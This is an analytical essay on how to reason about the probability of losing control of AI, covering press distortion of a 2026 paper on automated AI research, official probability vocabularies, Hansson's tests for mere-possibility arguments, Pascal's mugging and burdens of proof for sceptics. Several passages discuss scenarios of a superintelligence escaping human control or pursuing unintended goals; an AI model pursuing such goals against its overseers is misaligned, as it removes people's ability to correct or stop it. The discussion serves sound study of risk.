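In *AI 2027*, the theft of the model gives the characters a reason for what they do next, as the invasion of Poland did in the Istanbul forecasting study. A reader who would have given a 5% chance to "people lose control of AI by 2030" might give 10% to something like the whole story. If she had chosen 5% because she couldn't see how people would lose control, and the story describes a route she finds credible, she can reasonably raise that number. But she would be wrong to give the story a higher probability than she now gives the plain claim.

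Sceptics who find the biological weapons far-fetched may make a related mistake and reject the whole idea of losing control, although most ways of losing control don't involve such weapons. Both kinds of reader can check their judgement by estimating the probability of the scenario without its names, dates and weapons, and then asking how much those details should lower it.

### From paper to headline

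On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the possibility that AI will speed up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. Some of the co-authors were newsworthy in themselves, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

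In the paper's abstract, they ask whether automated research could radically accelerate AI progress and answer, "Preliminary evidence suggests that it could." In the body, they describe "a coherent pathway" to an explosion, one consistent with the existing evidence. They are claiming that an explosion is plausible, without giving it a probability. They are most confident about the preceding step, writing that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years. They acknowledge "much uncertainty" but say the stakes justify urgent preparation.

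Their most quotable number is that a year's progress at today's pace might come to take about five weeks. It depends on a quantity r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough automated research labour to make the next improvement come sooner. When r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the labour grows, and progress fades. A study of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so nine doublings take

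4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and by then progress is at least ten times as fast as today.

This holds only if AI does all the research, r stays the same, and computing power, data and slow training runs don't limit progress. An endnote gives 90% intervals for r with lower bounds of 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so in two of the three areas the evidence is compatible with an r too low for an explosion.

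GovAI, a research group in which Chan works, published the summary *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* It kept the word "could" and attributed the idea of full automation within a few years to "some experts". The wording of such summaries matters because reporters may repeat it. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 British university press releases on health research with the original papers and the resulting news stories. When a release exaggerated what a study implied about cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't.

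Reporters mostly kept the paper's main hedge. In *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web, Stan (2026) wrote that automated research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion and, like the paper, attributed the forecast about months-long research projects to "some tentative extrapolations". Olson (2026) was less consistent in the Axios story *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Olson wrote that, according to the researchers, models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, a much stronger claim than any in the paper. Further down, Olson wrote that they consider an explosion "far from certain". That corrects the "will", but a reader could take "far from certain" to mean any probability from 1% to 90%.

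Seoul Shinmun ran the starkest headline, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026). Its second half means "in an intelligence explosion, human extinction". The paper says that a loss of control "could potentially" lead to a range of catastrophes including, "at the extreme", the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The headline drops all these qualifications, though the article restores "can" and "in the extreme case". Editors often write headlines, so the reporter may not be to blame.

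Other outlets changed smaller things:

- The paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that months-long AI research projects will be automated by mid-2028. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, made it the researchers' own view that most such projects could be automated within two years.
- The Chinese report 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, kept the condition of full automation in its summary of the five-week figure but dropped the others, which it gives only further down. The summary adds that without immediate regulation humanity "will" face a systemic loss of control.
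- The Brazilian magazine story Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) says in its headline that the pace of AI "can become uncontrollable". The text says that the tenfold acceleration happens only if nothing holds the process back, and that no explosion has begun.

Headlines such as MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), which says that the godfathers of AI have warned of a rapid "intelligence explosion", use neither "could" nor "will". A warning doesn't show how likely the event is, since people warn of both nearly certain and very unlikely floods. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* does use "will", but only for what the researchers are worried about, and a nervous passenger can worry that the plane will crash without expecting it to.

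Translation can also blur the difference between "possible" and "probable". Where the paper says that an explosion driven by software is "possible", enikos.gr's *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* uses "πιθανή", which can mean "possible" but often means "probable". A careful reader could therefore understand "probable" where a careful translator meant "possible".

These few stories don't show how often the press strengthens claims about AI, but readers do notice some of the differences in wording. Rachel Adams and colleagues (2017) had people rate headlines by how strongly they implied that one thing caused another. People rated headlines with "makes" or "increases" strongest, those with "can make" or "can increase" next, and those with "might cause" or "linked to" weakest. An editor who replaces "might" with "can" therefore makes the claim stronger to readers,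 although few editors would think of it as a change.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found in three experiments with 10,800 people that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that headlines affect how worried people are. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the strength of the wording, because the experiments varied the subject of the headlines and did not compare "could" with "will".

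### Fixed vocabularies and printed numbers

Kent's remedy was a table that tied a few expressions to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about twelve. His colleagues were slow to adopt it. Kesselman (2008) reviewed 58 years of American intelligence estimates and found little consistency in the wording. The most common expression was "will", with more than 700 uses, although analysts can almost never justify certainty. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, says in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that there was "a real injunction" against ever using numbers to explain probability.

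The intelligence agencies and the IPCC now both have official tables, but they don't match:

| Expression | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", but a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". A reader of both kinds of report would have to remember which table applies, and Budescu's volunteers did poorly even with only one table.

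Readers understand words like "likely" better when the numbers are printed in the same sentence. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the probability terms used in intelligence reports on 924 people. With no guidance, people's readings matched the official meaning 32% of the time. When the range followed the words in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the words, did not help substantially. In most of the 24 countries Budescu's group studied, numbers beside the words also brought readers closer to what the IPCC meant.

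Even so, a third of the readings were wrong, although the sentence gave the answer. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark (2018) also found that some people who read "unlikely" expected an outcome beyond anything that had been observed, whether or not a percentage appeared beside the word.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty lowers readers' trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people. A numerical range around an estimate reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The estimates were of present facts, such as unemployment, so the result may not carry over to forecasts about AI.

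Researchers have tested how readers understand separate scales for likelihood and confidence much less than how they understand the likelihood words. The scales work only if readers notice that "low confidence" does not mean "unlikely", a distinction most people don't make when they talk.

Neither official table has an entry for "could", "possible" or "plausible", the words that the September paper's argument mostly depends on. Its 22 signatories would have to agree on a probability range before they could print one beside "could". They include people who work at AI companies and people who want governments to restrict those companies, so their private estimates may differ as widely as those of Kent's colleagues did in 1951.

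## Acting on a mere possibility or a small probability

People often have to decide what to do about a danger when they can justify saying only that it could happen. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that goes directly from such a claim to a decision. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) gives two forms of the argument, in which A is something we might do and B is a result.

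The negative form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So we should not do A.

The positive form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should happen.
3. So we should do A.

An example of the negative form is "Nanotechnology could give governments a means of mind control, so we should not develop it." An example of the positive form is "Nanodevices could clear blocked arteries, so we should develop them." Hansson chose nanotechnology because nobody knew enough about it to give its dangers a meaningful probability. He noticed that enthusiasts and critics each saw the uncertainty in the other side's predictions but played down the uncertainty in their own.

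### A pistol and a nanodevice

Some arguments from mere possibility are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down.

Suppose someone wants to stop research on nanodevices that would carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices could have toxic effects that doctors discover only after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive than the one about the pistol, since the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Patients may lose a cure if the research stops, whereas the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. The toxic effect is also only a guess, while everybody knows how a loaded pistol kills.

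Such arguments are also too easy to produce. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, and against choosing the ones that suit what we already believe. In his later paper on neuroethics, he adds that the selection is most likely to be biased when only one side has resources or passionate supporters. People can also go on fearing something after the grounds for the fear have gone. Geneticists suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them with safeguards the next year, but more than four decades later some activists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects.

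Sometimes a speaker can replace "could" with a probability. A smoker who hears that cigarettes could kill him may answer that newspapers say the same about eggs and meat. The speaker can then reply that smoking kills about half of all smokers early. Hansson designed his tests for cases where nobody can give a probability.

### Two tests

The test of alternative effects is to ask whether the same action could also have an opposite result. A mere possibility argument fails if that result is at least as plausible and important as the one the argument is based on. For example, some people opposed nanotechnology because armies could use insect-sized flying robots for attacks. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars by making each side better informed about the other. Hansson doesn't decide which result is more plausible, but he says that anyone who uses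 the argument has to compare them.

The test of alternative causes is to consider what could happen if we don't take the action. One argument against nanotechnology was that it would widen the gap between rich and poor, because only some people would have access to it. Hansson replies that the same could happen with any useful new technology, including one funded in place of nanotechnology. He also applies the test to an argument for nanotechnology, that it could make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Biotechnology might do that first, and without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, this possibility is at most a reason to support research in general.

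"No less plausible" covers cases where nobody can tell which result is more plausible, so the tests work without probabilities. But we have to use any evidence that one result is more plausible. A tie only cancels the original argument. Hansson admits this in a note, although his formal versions end with the opposite conclusion, for instance that we should do A after all.

Evidence can make the tests easier to apply. Hansson considers the claim that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, could cause autism. Studies have found that autism is no more common in vaccinated people than in unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Scientists can't rule out every conceivable link, but in that sense it is just as possible that the vaccine prevents autism, or that strawberry ice cream causes it.

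By 2011 Hansson had put the tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They are more serious if they are novel, have no limit in space or time, or interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision after things have turned out in various ways, and choose an option that would still be defensible.

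### "AI could end humanity, so stop"

In this argument, A is building superintelligence and B is human extinction. The test of alternative effects requires an opposite result at least as plausible and important as B. One candidate is that superintelligence could save people now alive from ageing and disease. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

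Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, nearly all of whom will die within a century anyway. If extinction and rescue are equally plausible, and only these people count, the argument for a permanent halt fails.

The argument is stronger if future generations count too, because people who die of old age leave descendants and extinction leaves none. The opposite result would then have to be that superintelligence saves humanity from another cause of extinction, such as an engineered plague. That is also possible, but it requires both a second danger and a machine that prevents it. Bostrom doesn't settle this. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside how to minimise existential risk,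 and that other important factors would affect the best date all things considered.

The test of alternative causes is whether extinction is just as plausible without superintelligence. A nuclear war or an asteroid could cause extinction, but those dangers would also exist with superintelligence, unless the superintelligence removed them. Superintelligence adds the danger that a machine more capable than people pursues goals they didn't intend. The argument therefore passes this test if "stop" means that everybody stops.

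If only one company stops, the argument is much weaker, because its rivals could still build the machine and extinction might be almost as plausible as before. The company would need to show that stopping would slow its rivals or make an agreement easier to reach.

The demand that passes both tests, at least for people who count future generations, is that nobody build superintelligence until there is better reason to think people can control it. A delay keeps most of the hoped-for benefits, though they would come too late for anyone who dies in the meantime. Even Bostrom allows for a pause. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he says that under many assumptions the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

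### "AI could cure most diseases, so hurry"

Here A is developing AI as fast as possible and B is a cure for most diseases. Hurrying could also have the opposite effect, by leading to a superintelligence that nobody controls and that kills everyone, including the patients. The knowledge of biology that leads to cures could also help somebody create a new disease. As bare possibilities, these are no less plausible than the cures, and avoiding extinction matters at least as much as curing disease. So the argument fails the test of alternative effects if hurrying means racing towards superintelligence.

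For some narrower kinds of AI, catastrophe is less plausible than benefit. For example, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins could plausibly bring medical benefits, but it is hard to give a credible account of how it would end humanity.

The argument is also weak on the test of alternative causes, because people can develop AI without hurrying. AI that arrives ten years later could cure the same diseases, and ordinary medical research might cure some of them first, so hurrying only brings the cures forward. The remaining claim is that people whom AI would have cured may die because of a delay, and supporting it requires an estimate of how many.

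Both surviving claims should be weighed together in one calculation. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. If we count only people now alive and treat every death alike, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the bad outcome by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.075 points. Counting future generations would lower it further.

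These assumptions are crude, but they show what the two sides would have to argue about. Nobody can work out how much safer a year of delay would make us just from the claims "could end humanity" and "could cure most diseases".

### From "possible" to "above zero"

Many philosophers hold that we should give every possibility a probability above zero, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. The rule has exceptions. For example, an infinitely sharp dart that hits a board must land on some exact point, although the chance of hitting any given point is zero. Even where the rule holds, it doesn't determine how far above zero the probability should be, so 30% and 10⁻³⁰ both satisfy it.

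Hansson quotes Michael King and colleagues as saying there may be a "nonzero possibility" that some newly made chemical will start a chain reaction, obliterate the ozone layer and destroy all life on Earth. They think it would be ridiculous to ban chemical production for that reason, and Hansson adds that such a ban would end the development of new medicines.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström defends a standard argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk. The argument has two premises: superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Häggström considers the objection that a superintelligence might discover objective moral truths and act on them. He doubts this but won't give it a probability of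 1 or 0. Because he defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, the objection lowers the risk without removing it, and he says the conclusion still stands.

Häggström's reasoning is valid, but his definition makes the conclusion very weak. By the same definition, every chemistry laboratory poses an existential risk. He recognizes this problem, and says in a footnote that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", which is not what he means. He adds that he is not making an argument like Pascal's wager, the 17th-century claim that we should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. He puts the existential risk connected with AI at around 10% over the next hundred years, and gives his reasons in a book.

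A government should pay much more attention to the 10% estimate than to the claim that the risk is "nonzero". The objection about morality would then affect the estimate. Suppose a reader thinks the objection has a 20% chance of being right, and that the risk is zero if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. She should lower her estimate from 10% to 8%.

### Pascal's mugging

A vast reward or loss can make even a minute probability seem decisive. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that this is true. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal,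 so his expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal judges a choice by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, so he hands over his wallet. Doubting the mugger doesn't change this unless Pascal gives the promised payoff a probability of zero, because the mugger can always promise more.

Pascal might reply that the larger the offer, the less likely he thinks it is to be honored. Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why the probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger offer. On a common way of assigning priors, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is, and a few symbols can describe a gigantic number. In the notation he uses, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers containing that many 3s. Adding one symbol lowers the prior only a little but makes the stakes vastly larger.

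*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) answers that there could be many muggers. Another stranger might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out. This argument is very close to Hansson's test of alternative causes.

However, the possibility of a reward for refusing cancels out the possibility of a reward for paying only if the two are almost equally likely. If the mugger's promise makes a reward for paying just 2% likelier than a reward for refusing, Pascal gives up the equivalent of one day and gains two in expectation. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against him, since someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet. That seems right about muggers, but we can't assume that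 every remote possibility is offset by an opposite one.

They also deny that a tiny probability is enough reason to ignore a possibility. A man in an alley might knock you out at any of countless instants in the next few seconds, and the chance at each instant is tiny. If you ignored every tiny chance, you would ignore the whole danger and stay where you were. Walking away lowers all of these chances, and no opposing consideration offsets that benefit.

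### How small is too small?

The philosopher Huw Price, who wrote an essay in defence of taking warnings about AI seriously, answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing out that serious estimates of AI risk are not tiny. Häggström gives the same answer, and his figure of 10% is a thousand trillion times Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. This reply works against anyone who calls all concern about AI a mugging, but it leaves open how small a probability would have to be before the objection applied.

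One proposal for judging whether a probability is small enough to ignore is to count how often a person could take the same gamble. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success. Someone who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion times, would still almost certainly never win, so the average over endless repetitions is a poor guide to whether to accept. But a society that ignored 1,000 independent risks of one in 1,000 each would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters. This gives a rough idea of scale, but the cut-off depends on how many risks we group together.

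To show how much of the total comes from the size of the stakes, the table multiplies four probabilities of extinction separately by the 8 billion people now alive and by a hypothetical 10³⁰ future people.

| Probability of extinction | Expected loss, people now alive | Expected loss, 10³⁰ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10²⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10²³ |
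| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 | 10¹⁴ |

In the middle column, the expected loss shrinks to almost nothing at Pascal's probability. In the last column it stays enormous, and a speaker could keep it enormous at any probability by assuming more future people. The mugging objection therefore applies most clearly to arguments that would reach the same conclusion however low the probability was. An argument based on a 10% chance that everyone now alive will die doesn't have this weakness, because it would fail if the probability were one in 10 quadrillion.

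But the figures in the table cover the whole danger, and one person's action may change it very little. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance, and a donation would reduce that chance by one in a trillion. The donation would save 0.008 of a life on average if we count only people now alive, and 10¹⁸ lives if we count the hypothetical future people. The donor may then be in much the same position as Pascal, although the risk itself is large.

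Estimates of small probabilities can also be badly wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, recalls an influential 1975 report that gave an estimate of one case of core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Ten cases occurred in about 15,000 reactor years, or one per 1,500. The comparison is a little unfair, because the report studied American plants and the record covers reactors of many designs. Still, anyone who dismisses a danger because its estimated probability is one in 20,000 should ask how the estimate was made.

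### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The rocket company Thiokol supplied the rubber O-ring seals for the shuttle's boosters. Six months before the launch, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be below freezing, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous.

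Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. On 28 January 1986 the seals failed, and all seven people aboard died.

The officials had acted as though the engineers had to prove that the shuttle would explode. Price thinks the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to launch, because wrongly ignoring the warning would do far more harm than wrongly heeding it. For the same reason, emergency rooms admit many patients with chest pain who turn out not to be having a heart attack. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong proof before convicting, because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

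Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. He replies that we can attend to both. Leading AI scientists had warned of the danger, and he argues that the journal couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss their warning with the certainty that such a danger requires.

One objection Price answers is that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities, which nobody has for AI. He says the difference is only one of degree, because the engineers had no large trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on expert judgment. Estimates for the shuttle varied widely. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, or one flight in about 68. But the difference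 of degree is large, because Boisjoly's team had designed the part it was judging and knew how it would fail, while AI researchers are judging a machine that doesn't exist.

The other objection is Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability is enough when the stakes are high, someone can use one to forbid anything. Price accepts this as a reasonable point, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but at 10% hardly anyone would need a special principle to take the danger seriously. The principle matters more for a sceptic who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and thinks it can be ignored because it is unlikely.

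Taking a warning seriously also requires less sacrifice than doing what it recommends. NASA could have delayed the launch a few days for warmer weather, but halting AI might deprive people of the cures that Bostrom hopes for. A low bar for action is easier to defend when the action is funding research into a danger than when it is banning a technology.

Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. If governments applied that limit to every option, they would also have to reject a permanent ban on superintelligence, because nobody can show that humanity has less than one chance in 10 million of dying out from something that superintelligence would have prevented.

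## What a sceptic has to show at each level

A sceptic would find it very hard to show that the risk from AI is below Price's limit of one in 10 million. To persuade someone who starts at 10%, she would need evidence that is about 1.1 million times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't, and nobody has evidence that strong about a machine that doesn't exist. Most sceptics are trying to show something weaker. What they have to show depends on the strength of the claim they are answering, and on whether they deny it or only decline to accept it.

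The weaker a claim is, the stronger its denial. Someone who denies that a disaster has at least a 90% chance can hold any figure from 0 up to 90%. Someone who denies that it has at least a 1% chance has to defend a figure in the bottom hundredth of the scale. "Possible" is weaker still, so to deny it is to say that the thing can't happen at all. For the claim "by 2040 superintelligence will be built, and people will lose control of it", the burdens are these:

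| Claim | What someone who denies it asserts | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | It can't happen | Something known that rules out every route to it |
| It is plausible | No credible account leads there | A step that fails in every account on offer, or a fact that would defeat them all |
| It has a 10% chance | The chance is lower (or higher) | A different figure or range, with reasons |
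| It is certain | It might not happen | One live alternative |

Hardly anyone can do what the top row requires, for lack of anything like the cosmic ray evidence about black holes.

In the second row, a sceptic may have to refute more than one account. If governments signed and enforced a treaty on AI, Dung's account of rivals who can't agree to hold back would fail. But a government laboratory with no rivals could still lose control of its own system, and a worried person could switch to that account. A worldwide limit on computing power, enforced until 2040, would be a defeating fact if it was strict enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

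How much a sceptic has to show in the bottom row depends on what kind of certainty the speaker has in mind. If the speaker claims that her evidence rules out every alternative, a bare possibility is enough to refute her. Yudkowsky and Soares are better read as morally certain, so a critic has to offer an alternative credible enough to affect what people should do. A sceptic who answers "they will" with "they won't" is claiming much more than this row requires, because she is now certain of the opposite.

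Sceptics have an advantage because the example joins two claims and they need to defeat only one. Suppose a sceptic grants a 90% chance of losing control of any superintelligence. If she has good reason to put the chance of anyone building one by 2040 below 11%, she can still put the chance of both below 10%.

### Denying and declining

A person can decline to believe that the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy is even without believing that it is odd. Likewise, a jury can find a defendant not guilty even if some jurors suspect that he did it.

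To decline a claim about AI, a sceptic only has to show that the reasons for it fall short. She can point out that an account skips a step, or that no tested method lies behind a 10% estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor make that second complaint, and they don't need a lower estimate of their own to make it. But someone who rejects every argument for 10% and offers none for any other figure hasn't given a reason to think that the risk is 1%, so she can't go on to treat it as negligible. (With certainty, declining and denying come to almost the same thing. Anyone with a good reason not to be certain has found a doubt, and a doubt is all that the denial needs.)

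It is often unclear whether a sceptic is denying a claim or only saying that it lacks evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. She called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Very unlikely" is a denial and needs a low estimate with reasons, while "speculative" may only mean that there is little evidence. She also said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". People who say "I don't believe it will rain" usually mean that they expect no rain, so Mitchell probably meant that such a system would care. That is a forecast about a machine nobody has built, and it needs as much support as the opposite forecast.

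Some sceptics argue only that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. A person could accept a 10% risk of extinction and still argue this way. But the argument depends on a claim about causes, which the sceptic has to support. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made people worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They examined such arguments because these were common in newspapers and interviews, but hardly any scholarly papers had set them out carefully.

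### When the standard changes halfway

When an argument shifts from one level to another, what a sceptic has to show can change without anyone saying so. Suppose a campaigner wants a worldwide ban on training larger AI systems, and everyone agrees that the ban is justified only if the chance of losing control is at least 2%. A sceptic says that the danger is far-fetched. The campaigner replies that the sceptic can't prove it impossible. She admits this, and he concludes that the ban should go ahead.

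The sceptic has failed to show that the chance is zero, but she only needed to show that it was below 2%. She has conceded only that the chance is above zero, and it could still be 0.001%. The campaigner has given no reason for 2% or any other figure. His conclusion depends on how likely the outcome is, but he has argued for it only by asking her to prove that the outcome is impossible.

To rebut a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AI will escape human control by 2040, a sceptic needs a reason for a figure well below 10%. It is unfair to reply that nobody can prove it will happen, because the forecaster already thinks it probably won't. If 2040 passes without an escape, that is only weak evidence for the sceptic. The forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who had ruled out an escape would have given it 100%, which is only about 1.1 times as high.

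Price also gives sceptics the heavier burden because of the stakes, and he thinks that anyone who finds this unfair has misunderstood risk management. He is right about decisions, but high stakes don't make an outcome more likely. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% needs the same kind of reasons for that figure whether seven lives or eight billion depend on it. The stakes affect how low the figure has to be, and how sure of it she has to be, before she advises a government to ignore the danger. Price asks whether dismissive experts have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. A sceptic who only declines to accept the 10% figure can answer that easily, since she hasn't advised anyone to ignore the danger.

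### Where the burden comes from

People often find a forecast too wild to believe even when they can't name a flaw in it. Holden Karnofsky suggested in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that this reaction usually comes from some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, we can point out that there may be millions of start-ups and that hardly any end up like Google. That gives us a prior, and she then has to say what makes her company different. On this account, the burden of proof is the distance between the prior and the claim.

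Karnofsky was defending forecasts of his own. By "transformative AI" he meant mainly AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also thought there was a 15 to 30% chance that this century would turn out to be the most important in history, in one sense or another. (He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had produced several of the reports he used.)

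The lowest prior he considers comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so the prior for this century is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, which Karnofsky thinks is possible, the prior is below one in 10 million.

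Karnofsky replies that the centuries aren't alike, because if civilisation lasts that long, we live very near its beginning. If people will found a stable civilisation across the galaxy at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which they do. He admits that this is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate. To close the gap, he points to other ways in which the present is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

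A much lighter burden comes from a report by Tom Davidson, who tried to forecast AI using as little information about it as possible. He imagines a forecaster who knows how long people have been trying to build artificial general intelligence, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. Karnofsky compares this to an old puzzle in which someone has to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, knowing nothing about astronomy except that it has risen on each of the last N days.

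The simplest answer to the puzzle treats every possible daily chance of failure as equally likely at the start. Applied to AI, with one attempt a year, it gives

P(success in the next m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

where n is the number of years that people have tried and failed. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so the chance of success in the following 15 years was 15/81, or about 19%. That is too crude, because the same rule gives AI a 50% chance of succeeding in its very first year. Davidson extended methods of this kind and reached a best guess of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%. His best guesses for 2060 and 2100 were 13% and 20%.

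A short history of failure is weak evidence against success, even without any facts about how AI works. If people had tried and failed for 3,000 years, the rule would give only a 0.5% chance of success in the next 15.

Sceptics can also start from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI could make it grow by perhaps 100% a year. If such a change were close, growth should already have been speeding up, but in 2021 the richest economies were stagnating. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable view, and it made him especially doubtful of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, and according to one report he cites, the long trend would lead to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 if it resumed. He warns against relying on that projection. The two sides get different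 priors from the same history because one looks at the last 200 years and the other at thousands.

Finally, sceptics say that excited technologists have always claimed that thinking machines were imminent. As Karnofsky reads the record, expectations were too high from 1956 to about 1973, but few experts after that predicted human-level AI for the near future, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Even if the sceptics are right about the record, a claim that technologists always make, whether or not it is true, is not evidence either way. That is a reason to ignore the claim and leave the prior unchanged.

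### How much evidence a prior demands

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

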